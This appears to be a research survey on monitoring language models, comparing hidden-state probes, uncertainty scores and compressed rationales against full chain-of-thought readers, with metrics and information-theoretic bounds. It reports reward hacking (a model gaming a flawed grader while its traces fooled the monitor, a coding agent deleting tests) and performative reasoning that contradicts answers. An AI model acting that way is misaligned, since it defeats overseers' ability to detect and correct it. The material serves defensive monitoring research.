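# Can AI monitors use hidden states, token uncertainty and compressed rationales instead of reading the full chain of thought?

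## What monitors read and how much information a summary can keep

AI monitoring means watching an AI system while it works and raising an alarm when its behaviour looks dangerous. The monitored system is usually a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A monitor is a second system that takes in some record of the exchange and returns a single number, called a risk score. The operator picks a threshold, and any exchange that scores above it triggers a response the operator has chosen, such as a refusal, a pause or a human review.

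The monitor is most often a language model that reads the entire trace (a full-trace reader). *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) gives the usual reason for reading the trace, which is that harmless-looking code may serve a malicious purpose that the final output alone may not reveal.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) turns a reading into a risk score by asking the reader, an open-weight language model called Qwen3-14B, a yes-or-no question. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" gets 0.10, the risk score is 0.75.

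### Why avoid the full text

A monitor that reads the full chain of thought runs a second model over every token the first one wrote, so the compute it needs grows with the length of the reasoning. A probe, a small classifier trained on the first model's internal vectors, avoids this second pass because the first model computes those vectors anyway. In a preliminary comparison on harmful prompts in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes outperformed much larger language-model monitors. Reading the full chain of thought also delays the verdict until the first model has finished reasoning and the second has processed the text, which may be too late if the first model has already run a command or sent a message.

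The text can also be incomplete. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open-weight reasoning models received misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint swayed the model, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint's influence. A monitor that read only the answer would miss that influence in 55.4% of the cases where the trace mentions it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports more favorable results for the written trace. A language model graded traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains every step needed to reach the answer). Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. But the grading included only correct answers to very hard questions, where a model probably has to write out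 its working to succeed, and the study did not test models that were trying to evade a monitor. A model can use a hint to choose between two answers without writing out any working, which may be why the two studies' results differ so much.

A trace that misleads a monitor is worse than one that leaves information out. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. A monitor that read the full trace looked for cheating, and its verdict counted towards the model's reward. By the end of training, 97% of the answers exploited the flaw, but the monitor's verdicts were right only 6% of the time because the traces looked like honest mathematics. When the monitor's verdict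 was left out of the reward, its accuracy still ended at 32%. On a programming task, also with the verdict left out, accuracy ended at 92%, so the damage depends on the environment.

### Five compact inputs

Hidden states, which many papers call activations, are the vectors that a model computes inside its layers for each token. A linear probe merges the vectors of all tokens into one, for instance by averaging. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes this score as $\theta^T \mathrm{Agg}(A)$, where $A$ has one row per token and $\theta$ is the learned direction. An attention probe also learns how much each token should count. To catch requests for weapon designs, a developer would record hidden states from labelled conversations and fit $\theta$ so that the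 harmful conversations score high. Both kinds of probe require access to the model's internals.

Token uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, usually measured by entropy. If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits. A related measure is the margin between two candidate answers. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) use this margin to judge whether a user's hint changed a model's answer. They reason that a narrow preference for the hinted answer suggests the model would have answered differently without the hint.

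Uncertainty scores need output probabilities but no access to the inner layers. However, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that enough next-token probabilities determine the model's final hidden state up to a linear transformation. An interface that returns a long list of probabilities therefore provides the last layer's vector in another form, while a single entropy value keeps almost none of that information.

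A contradiction score is a separate classifier's estimate, based only on the text, of the probability that two passages cannot both be true. If a reasoning step dates a bridge's opening to 1932 and the final answer dates it to 1923, the score should be close to one.

For systems that retrieve documents before they answer, attribution overlap compares the documents an answer cites with the documents that influenced it. Suppose an answer cites documents A and B, but when documents are removed one at a time, the answer changes only when B or C is missing. Only B is both cited and influential, so the overlap is one document out of three. A monitor can read the citations as plain text, but finding the influential documents requires either running the model repeatedly with documents missing or tracing influence through its internals.

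Rationale embeddings replace a passage of reasoning of any length with a vector of fixed length, say 768 numbers. A monitor can measure how close a new rationale's embedding is to those of known bad ones. A separate encoder computes the vector from the text, so such a monitor works on any model whose reasoning trace is visible.

### How to score a monitor

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for research but somewhat less relevant in practice, where an operator has to choose one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator needs to measure. It is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when it is allowed to flag, say, 10% of the good ones.

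F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The remaining metric, g-mean², is recall (also called the true-positive rate) times the true-negative rate, the share of good cases that raise no alarm. Xiong and colleagues use this product unmodified.

Suppose a monitor goes through 100 bad and 900 good transcripts, catches 80 of the bad ones and raises 90 false alarms.

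| Metric | Calculation | This monitor | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (true-positive rate) | 80 / 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 90 / 900 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 80 / 170 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 160 / 270 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| g-mean² | 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Plain accuracy would mislead here because the monitor is right on 890 of 1,000 transcripts, while one that never raised an alarm would be right on 900. Under g-mean², a monitor that flags nothing or everything scores zero, and one that flags at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses balanced accuracy, the simple average of the two rates, for the same purpose. The monitor in this example has a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

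Results at a single threshold narrow the AUROC to a range. A random bad transcript scores above the threshold with probability 0.80 and a random good one scores below it with probability 0.90, so the monitor correctly ranks at least 72% of pairs of one bad and one good transcript. It ranks at least 2% of pairs wrongly, because the bad transcript scores below the threshold and the good one above it with probability 0.20 × 0.10. The AUROC is therefore between 0.72 and 0.98. F1 depends on the mix of good and bad transcripts. With 100 good transcripts instead of 900 and the same two rates, it would rise from 0.59 to 0.84.

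Many experiments plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint towards one answer, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the cue mattered. For a single response, nobody knows whether the model would have given the same answer without the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a version of g-mean² by Guan and colleagues that works with rates over groups of responses. The metric multiplies an adjusted true-positive rate by the geometric mean of two true-negative rates, one for prompts without the cue and one for prompts where the cue was present but the model did not give the cued answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's own document, uses the same evaluations. It selects test problems on one set of responses and scores them on another, because sampling noise would otherwise inflate the effects.

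Taking true-negative rates into account can change a conclusion based on detection rates alone. In one setting of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the monitor detected 11 percentage points more of the shifts in behaviour when the nudge behind them was explicit. But the g-mean² rose only from 0.486 to 0.496, because false alarms also increased.

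### The ceiling on any summary

Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data processing inequality is a basic theorem about it: for any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be the full text of an exchange and $Y$ the outcome that the monitor should predict. A summary $t(X)$ is computed from the text alone, so it cannot contain any information about $Y$ that $X$ lacks. This applies to contradiction scores, rationale embeddings and any shortened version of the trace. It also applies to attribution overlap if $X$ includes the retrieved documents and the influence estimate comes only from the text.

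A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while a long trace carries thousands. Anwar and colleagues calculate how many bits about the label a trace must supply when the prompt alone makes both labels equally likely. Accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% requires 0.531 and 99% requires 0.919. So a summary could in principle discard almost the whole trace without reducing the monitor's accuracy, provided it keeps the information about the label. What it must keep depends on the question. An embedding that preserves a passage's topic may obscure the word "not", which some labels depend on entirely.

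### Are hidden states a separate channel?

Hidden states look like a way around the ceiling, because they are not text. In an appendix, Anwar and colleagues bound how much they could add. Their model of cause and effect has the prompt $X$ produce two things, a written trace $Z_T$ and a path of internal activations $Z_L$. Both feed into the output, and the output determines the label $Y$. The appendix then compares two ideal monitors, one with the prompt and the trace, the other with the activations as well:

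$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}_{T,L} - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}_{T} \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z_L \mid X, Z_T)}.$$

The quantity under the root is the information that the activations hold about the label beyond the prompt and the trace. The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can ignore an extra input. The upper limit takes three steps. For any exchange, the difference in accuracy cannot exceed the total distance between the label probabilities that the two monitors would assign. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance in terms of a divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Jensen's inequality then moves the average under the root, and the average divergence equals the conditional information.

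With information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), 0.005 nats of extra information allows a gain of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the gain. The same argument supports a bound half as large, because the probability of any one label can differ by at most half the total distance.

The argument depends on $Z_L$ carrying information that is not in the text, which it does not do in an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states in its setup that the hidden state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. The model picks tokens by a random draw, but the transcript records the result of each draw, so with fixed weights the prompt and the written tokens determine every hidden state. The term under the root is therefore zero, and so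 is the largest possible gain, which means an ideal reader of the complete text would do as well as an ideal reader of the activations.

Hidden states also determine the input text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts lead to different hidden states, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. They also give an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the activations. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the main result concerns the final vector at the last token and holds with probability one over the random starting weights. The theorem applies to exact vectors and does not guarantee that a simple classifier can extract a particular label from them, let alone from an average over tokens.

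Oldfield and colleagues provide an empirical check. In their main task, a model judges who is at fault in a personal anecdote while a hint in the prompt suggests a verdict, and a monitor predicts whether the answer would have been different without the hint. The monitor is a small trainable add-on to the model that reads the stored internal states after the exchange has ended. The researchers also rebuilt those states from the transcript and the model's weights, by replaying the recorded tokens through the model. Monitors trained on the rebuilt states performed almost identically to monitors trained on the live run.

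They then changed the computation while keeping the words of the exchange the same. One control packed the original exchange into a single message, and another added a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start). Monitors trained on either version still had to predict what happened in the original run. Across four models, monitors using the original states scored at most 0.014 AUROC higher than those using the best control. Paraphrasing the anecdote, which does remove information about the exact wording, lowered AUROC by 0.067 to 0.102. The models had written reasoning switched off and chose between two one-token answers, so these figures may not apply to long traces.

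A true second channel would require information to enter the network by a route other than the tokens. The researchers created one in one of their preliminary tests by adding a vector directly to the internal states of Qwen3-14B, with a positive or negative sign chosen at random. Monitors with access to the internal states learned to identify the sign, even though neither the prompt nor the answer revealed it. Latent reasoning, in which a model computes intermediate steps as vectors and never writes them out, is not necessarily a second channel. If the vector steps involve no randomness, the prompt still determines them, but there is no text from which a reader could learn the steps without recomputing them.

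Hidden states can therefore beat text in only two cases. The text monitor may lack part of the context, such as the system prompt, a tool's reply or the part of the trace that the developer withholds. Or it may have the full context but be unable to extract the relevant information, because the ideal reader in the argument would need the monitored model's weights and would have to run the model on the transcript.

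### What a limited reader can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure for readers of limited ability. One first fixes a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader may use, for example all linear classifiers. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise at the true label that any rule in the set can reach given $X$, where surprise means minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule assigned to that label. Usable information is the reduction in surprise that the input makes possible:

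$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with encryption. With unlimited computing power, a reader could learn as much about the sender's plans from an encrypted message as from its plain version. A reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted message, so decrypting it creates usable information, even though decryption only computes a function of the message.

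The same thing happens in a small example with two random bits and a label that is "bad" when they differ. The bits determine the label, so they carry a full bit of information about it, but a linear classifier on the two bits can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the classifier has to give probabilities, as logistic regression does, it minimizes its average surprise by answering 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product of the two bits as a third input lets the classifier get every case right, even though the product is computed from the bits and adds no new information.

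A neural network's layers perform many such computations, which is why a probe with a few thousand weights can compete with a language model that reads every word. The layers can also make information harder for a probe to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may encode a label in such a tangled form that little of its total information is linearly usable, even when that total is high. The original states' small advantage of 0.014 AUROC in the experiment by Oldfield and colleagues fits this account. The controls kept every word and so had the same information in Shannon's sense, which means the advantage must come from how easily the monitor could use that information.

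Anwar and colleagues similarly divide the shortfall of a practical trace reader into an information gap and elicitation error. The information gap is the mismatch between what the reader predicts the model will do after a given trace and what the model really does. It is zero when the model monitors itself. Elicitation error is the error the reader would still make in judging the behaviour if it were given the output. They expect elicitation error to be the larger part at present, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their text. They also show how a monitor can do better with an input that contains less total information. A trace reader is certain to outperform an output reader when the trace's surplus of usable information exceeds the two readers' combined distance from the best rule in the set. The same argument would apply to a contradiction score or an embedding.

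Usable information can also put quite different inputs on a common scale, in bits, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) emphasises. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated from samples when the set of rules is not too complex. Comparing the AUROC of two inputs is a rougher version of the same measurement, and both depend on the reader as much as on the input.

### Three comparisons

The most important comparison is between a compact input and the full text, on the same cases and with the same context. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests whether activations add anything to what a capable observer could predict from the same visible history. In its tests with agents (models that use tools), that observer combines word statistics with forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model. A weaker baseline can make the compact input look better than it is. In *Why2Speak*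 (2026), probes beat a word-frequency classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned and by a wide margin afterwards, but the classifier saw only the prompt both times. The paper reasonably takes the later margin as a sign that the decision forms during the reasoning, but the margin does not show that the probe would beat a monitor that reads that reasoning. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) made the direct comparison for methods that translate activations into plain language. On some tasks, the activations gave no advantage over giving the input text to the model that writes the descriptions.

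Training can matter more than what a monitor reads. A probe has learned from labelled examples, while a language-model reader often gets only an instruction, so the probe may do better because of the labels rather than the activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* separates the effects of training and input by comparing a prompted text monitor, a fine-tuned text monitor and activation probes. In results from Oldfield and colleagues, the four models, asked without any training whether their answer would have changed, reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, while trained monitors reached 0.96 to 0.98 on the same exchanges. Training with labels raised AUROC by at least 0.17, more than ten times the benefit of using the original activations over a word-for-word copy.

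A trained monitor's score may also depend on quirks of its training data, so it needs an out-of-distribution test, on a different kind of data, as well as a test on familiar data. Even on familiar data, information from the test set can easily leak into how the monitor is built. *Why2Speak* chooses the layer for its probes without using the test data, because choosing the best layer afterwards would inflate the score. Oldfield and colleagues keep both versions of an anecdote, one with each hint, on the same side of the split between training and test. An input that needs no training can still do poorly on a new task. The answer margin of Qwen3-14B trailed the trained monitor by 0.05 AUROC on the anecdotes, but by 0.38 when the task was to detect whether an injected instruction had made the model approve a piece of code.

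## Predicting unsafe answers from hidden states and from text

Developers often turn a language model into a reasoning model by training it on worked maths and science problems, which can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) used such models to compare monitors that use hidden states with monitors that use text. Each monitor receives a harmful prompt and the model's reasoning, and predicts whether the answer will be safe (a refusal, or nothing of use to the person asking) or unsafe. The five open-weight models have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three are s1.1 models, trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and two are R1-Distill models, trained on 800,000 examples.

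### Cutting the reasoning sentence by sentence

The model writes a complete trace for a prompt, and the researchers split it into sentences. They remove the last sentence, then the last two, and so on, and each time have the model answer from what remains. An automatic evaluator labels each answer safe or unsafe. A 33-sentence trace therefore yields 33 labelled examples, each recording what the model would have answered if it had stopped thinking at that point.

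StrongReject, a public set of 313 harmful requests, gave 10,263 examples for s1.1-7B with traces capped at 500 tokens. Neighbouring examples share almost all their text, so the number of prompts is a better guide to how much training data the monitors effectively had. Chan and colleagues tested the monitors on prompts not used in training.

For sentence $i$, the probe reads $h_i$, the last layer's vector at the sentence's final token. This vector can reflect the prompt and all the reasoning so far. Principal component analysis then finds the 50 directions along which the training vectors vary most and keeps only the position along each, which gives a shorter vector $z_i$. Logistic regression turns that into a probability:

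$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^T z_i + b)}}.$$

The classifier learns only 51 numbers, the 50 weights in $w$ and the offset $b$. Without the reduction, it would have a weight for every entry of the hidden state and could overfit a small training set. The probe worked with as few as 50 examples. A small neural network trained on hidden states scored zero when data were scarce, because it never predicted the rarer class.

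There were four kinds of text monitor. The first was a large language model (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano or the reasoning model o4-mini) prompted with instructions and, in some runs, 100 labelled examples. The second was ModernBERT, a much smaller text model trained on labelled traces. The third was the benchmarks' own harmfulness classifiers, applied to the reasoning instead of the answer. The fourth was a group of seven computer science graduate students who read traces and made predictions.

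### How far the probe was ahead

The comparison with people used 100 training examples and 60 test items. Chan and colleagues report F1 out of 100, with safe answers as the positive class. The probe scored 62.1, the students who had not seen the training examples 57.0, and those who had 52.0. The OpenAI models scored between 45.5 and 53.8. Random guessing scored 18.8, which suggests that only about 11 of the 60 answers were safe. With so few, correctly identifying one more safe answer would raise F1 by five or six points, about as much as the probe's lead over the students who had not seen the training examples. This comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a probe beats a careful human reader.

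The tests on the full benchmarks are more informative. For each measure, the table below gives the best result from any text monitor, so results for different measures may come from different monitors. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, while F1 uses a single threshold.

| Model and benchmark | Best text F1 | Probe F1 | Best text PR-AUC | Probe PR-AUC |
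|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 52.0 | 71.1 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 65.0 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

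These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated July 2025. The abstract of the October revision reports that the probe beats the best alternatives by an average of 13 F1 points, a figure that is not in the July abstract. The seven leads in the table average 11.3 points, so the later figure must come from different results or a different selection of them.

The probe has the higher F1 in every row, but F1 is hard to interpret here. About 27% of s1.1-7B's answers on StrongReject were safe, so a monitor that labeled every answer safe would score 42.5. For s1.1-32B, whose answers were safe more often, the same monitor would score 61.9, less than five points below the best text method. Chan and colleagues report random baselines of 27.0 and 44.8, which make the text monitors look more capable than they were. The probe beats the always-safe monitor by 27 points for s1.1-7B and by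 13 for the largest model.

On both R1-Distill models, the probe had a higher F1 than a text-based harmfulness classifier, but not a higher PR-AUC. The classifier matched the probe's PR-AUC on the Qwen version and beat it by about seven points on the Llama version, so it ranked the Llama version's answers better and did worse only at the threshold used for F1. Training had adjusted the probe's threshold to this task, whereas the classifier's threshold came from a different task, judging finished answers. Retuning the classifier's threshold might remove much of the F1 gap.

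The probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4.1-nano was not fine-tuned for the task. Chan and colleagues tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the probe's training data, but OpenAI's moderation policy did not allow it. ModernBERT was trained on labels and still scored only 43.6 on StrongReject, barely above a monitor that never raises an alarm, so labels alone do not explain the probe's lead. But ModernBERT had to learn what matters in a trace from a few hundred prompts, while the probe started with vectors from a much larger model that had already processed the text. A fairer test would fine-tune a language model of the monitored model's size to read the traces.

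### Performative traces

In one example, a user asks s1.1 how to smuggle drugs across a border. In its reasoning, the model notes that smuggling is illegal, considers whether the request is for a novel, and decides that it should not describe real methods even then. Its answer lists methods anyway. The revised version of the paper by Chan and colleagues calls such traces performative, meaning that the reasoning consistently contradicts the final response as it goes on. It attributes most of the gap between the text classifiers and the probe to these traces. *Reasoning Theater* uses "performative" differently, to describe a model that has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

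A misleading trace can still contain information about the answer. If a model nearly always complied after writing that it should refuse, a reader who knew this could predict compliance from the stated refusal. The reader would need to know when this particular model complies despite its objections. A language model working from instructions has no way to determine that, and a harmfulness classifier only detects harmful content. The students could have learned it from the 100 labelled examples, but they reported finding no pattern. Some relied on the trace's length or on words such as "illegal", neither of which was consistently related to the outcome. The students who had studied the examples also agreed with each other less than the others did.

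Chan and colleagues conclude that hidden states are more reliable than text. Their data on the s1.1 models support the narrower claim that a simple classifier trained on a few hundred prompts can predict whether the answer will be safe more easily from hidden states than the tested readers can from the text. The traces were in coherent English, so unreadable text is unlikely to explain the difference.

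### Predicting before the reasoning ends

Once the model has answered, a monitor can check the answer itself. These experiments use the evaluator's verdict on the answer as the label, so no probe could score higher than the evaluator. A probe is useful mainly if it can predict an unsafe answer before the model gives it, while an operator can still stop the model.

Chan and colleagues tested early prediction on s1.1-7B with traces of up to 4,000 tokens, or about 239 sentences. They first trained a separate probe for each combination of the number of sentences already written and the number still to come. After 30 to 40 sentences, these probes predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of roughly 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, F1 was between 35 and 40 for distant predictions.

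A probe from the main experiment, which had never been trained to look ahead, did better. The researchers take this as a sign that the model decides early whether to comply and that later sentences mostly elaborate on the decision. The amount of training data may also explain the result, because a probe for one exact combination gets at most one example per prompt, while the main experiment provides one for every sentence of every trace.

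The reused probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues judge that a reliable prediction needs about half the trace. For the R1-Distill models, F1 levelled off instead. The starting value of about 50 can only come from the prompt, because the model has written nothing yet. Some requests are probably so blatant that the model nearly always refuses them, and a probe that detects such requests will appear to predict the model's decision. One way to separate detecting blatant requests from predicting the decision is to compare safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

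Later work extends the finding to other model families. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning in GPT-OSS, Phi, OLMo and Qwen models. The probe predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of at least 0.85. One token of reasoning adds almost nothing to the prompt, so this result, too, mostly concerns how the model reacts to a request. An operator could therefore flag many requests before the model generates the rest of its reasoning, but the result doesn't show how well a probe would detect a switch between refusal and compliance partway through.

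In Chan and colleagues' experiments, longer traces slightly lowered the text classifiers' scores, while the probe's score stayed at around 70. Stronger monitors can benefit from longer reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that the monitor's g-mean² tended to rise as the monitored models reasoned for longer. The monitor also did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone. These tasks differ from predicting refusals, but the poor results of text classifiers from early 2025 do not apply to every monitor that reads text.

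### Following a probe through the trace

Chan and colleagues' probe uses only one token per sentence. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with two ways of pooling (combining the vectors of many tokens). They tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma-4 models. Their probe is a small neural network applied to several layers, with a final step that learns how to weight them, so nobody has to choose the best layer.

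Pooling also determines what the probe's score looks like when it updates after every token. Let $z_t$ be the vector that the probe computes at token $t$, $m_t$ the running average and $c_t$ the running maximum, taken separately for each entry of the vector. Then

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{z_t - m_{t-1}}{t}, \qquad c_t = \max(c_{t-1}, z_t).$$

At token 2,000, a new vector moves the average only 1/2,000 of the way toward it. The averaged signal is therefore smooth but responds less and less, and it may barely show a late change in the model's plans. The maximum keeps the highest value so far for each entry, so its entries never fall. The risk score can still move in either direction because the probe can give some entries negative weight. A probe that reads only the latest token is far more erratic, and its probability changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next.

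The table shows the AUROC for predicting harmful answers on the WildGuard test set, averaged over the seven models. One set of probes was trained on templated questions that asked the model whether a given passage was harmful. The other was trained on the model's own reasoning, labelled by the answer that followed.

| Tokens the probe uses | Trained on template questions | Trained on the model's own reasoning |
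|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.705 | 0.855 |
| Average over tokens | 0.931 | 0.954 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.921 | 0.960 |

Qwen3-Next-80B, the best of three language models that read the traces, averaged 0.822 without training for the task. A last-token probe trained on the monitored model's own reasoning did only slightly better, and one trained on template questions did much worse. Pooling raised the first probe's score by about 0.10 and the second's by more than 0.20. Chan and colleagues used the hidden state of only one token, so they may have underestimated how well hidden states can predict unsafe answers.

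In what appears to be an earlier abstract of the study, covering four models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that average pooling performed near-randomly. In the fuller version, however, average and maximum pooling perform about equally well. The remaining advantage of maximum pooling is that it separates the scores of harmful and harmless responses more widely, which makes a threshold easier to set.

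Chrabąszcz and colleagues emphasise that probes trained on template questions work nearly as well as probes trained on the model's own reasoning, which takes much more effort to collect. With averages the difference is about 0.02, but with maxima the two Gemma-4 models lost 0.10 and 0.12. The small difference with averages also makes it unclear what the probes detect, because a probe trained on template questions learns to recognise harmful content but gets no information about whether the model complied with a request. WildGuard includes harmless prompts, so a probe can score well there partly by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Chan and colleagues used only harmful prompts, which makes their task harder in this respect.

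A better test is to use only the samples where the trace and the answer differ in harmfulness, which made up 3% to 12% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. The probes detected roughly 40% of these cases at a false-positive rate of 5%. Hidden states therefore help in the situation that Chan and colleagues call performative, but a monitor based on them would still miss more than half of these cases.

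The second part of the study uses the whole series of scores, which it calls a probe trajectory, instead of one final score. A second classifier receives a list of features that describe the trajectory:

- its average, maximum and variance;
- the slope of a line fitted through it, and the size of its falls and recoveries;
- differences between the first, middle and last third of the reasoning;
- sudden movements where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins;
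- the number of peaks and how long the score stays high.

Two traces that end with the same score can differ in all of these. A score that starts high and falls may mean the model has recognised a harmful request and is about to refuse, while a score that climbs may mean its reasoning is moving towards compliance.

The trajectory features improved AUROC in every case where the single-score probe scored below 0.70, by 0.217 on average, but added little where the probe was already strong. On a second safety dataset, Aegis, the single-score probe trained on WildGuard data scored 0.307 and 0.462 for the two Gemma-4 models, both worse than guessing. A trajectory classifier trained on the same data raised these to 0.802 and 0.835. For the other five models, the gain on Aegis averaged just under 0.05, and one got slightly worse. The trajectory features seem most useful when a probe has failed on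 unfamiliar data, a problem that *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* examines across nine tasks. They brought no significant improvement on cases where the trace and answer disagreed.

### Attempts and successes as training labels

A monitor also depends on which behaviours are labelled as bad in its training data. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen3-8B, a coding agent that sometimes cheats, for example by deleting a test that its program fails. This is called reward hacking because the agent earns its reward without doing the task. The monitor reads hidden states while the agent writes code, so the results concern program text, not a reasoning trace. The agent's instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and it rarely cheated when a prompt did not invite cheating.

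Jiang and colleagues gave each run two labels. The first marks any attempt to cheat. The second marks only successful attempts, where the program passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. If the agent deletes one test and then fails another, the run is positive under the first label and negative under the second. They trained each monitor once with each label. They calculated AUROC separately for each programming problem and then averaged the results, so a monitor could not score well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely. The results below are for problems where the agent could edit the tests.

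| Monitor's input | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averages and last tokens | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Hidden states, eight highest-scoring tokens | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Word frequencies | 0.946 | 0.331 | 0.789 |
| Code text (CodeBERT, a small language model) | 0.981 | 0.252 | 0.737 |

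Most monitors trained on successes ranked attempts to cheat below honest work. This happened because only 294 of the 11,003 training attempts on problems with editable tests succeeded, so about 97% of the cheating had the same label as honest programs. The reversal occurred with both hidden states and text, and it persisted when the researchers matched the two labels for coverage of positive examples. It was much weaker on problems with read-only tests, where most attempts succeeded. The last column is less certain because the successes in the test set came from only 20 problems, and three of those problems accounted for 80% of the successes.

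Chan and colleagues' labels have a similar ambiguity. An answer counts as safe if the evaluator finds nothing harmful in it, whether the model refused or tried to help and failed. If a small model tries to answer a dangerous question but gives a useless answer, that answer is labelled safe, even though a more capable model that was equally willing to help would have given a harmful one. A probe trained on these labels may learn to predict the model's competence as well as its willingness to help.

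With attempts as the label, hidden states had only a small advantage over simple text features on Jiang and colleagues' full test set. The best monitor using only hidden states recorded while the model wrote the code reached an AUROC of 0.987. Running the model again over the finished files and reading the hidden states from that run raised this to 0.998 but took about ten times as long. Logistic regression on 22 features of the finished files, such as expected outputs copied into the program and edits to the tests, reached 0.985. The language model that assigned the labels also had access to some of these features, which may have raised the regression's score. Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the files without training for the task, reached 0.785. Combining the hidden states from writing the code with the file features gave 0.997 without a second run, so each caught cases that the other missed.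 *Activation Monitoring* had already found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. Hidden states can also be scored before the files are complete, and they gave an AUROC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the final turn.

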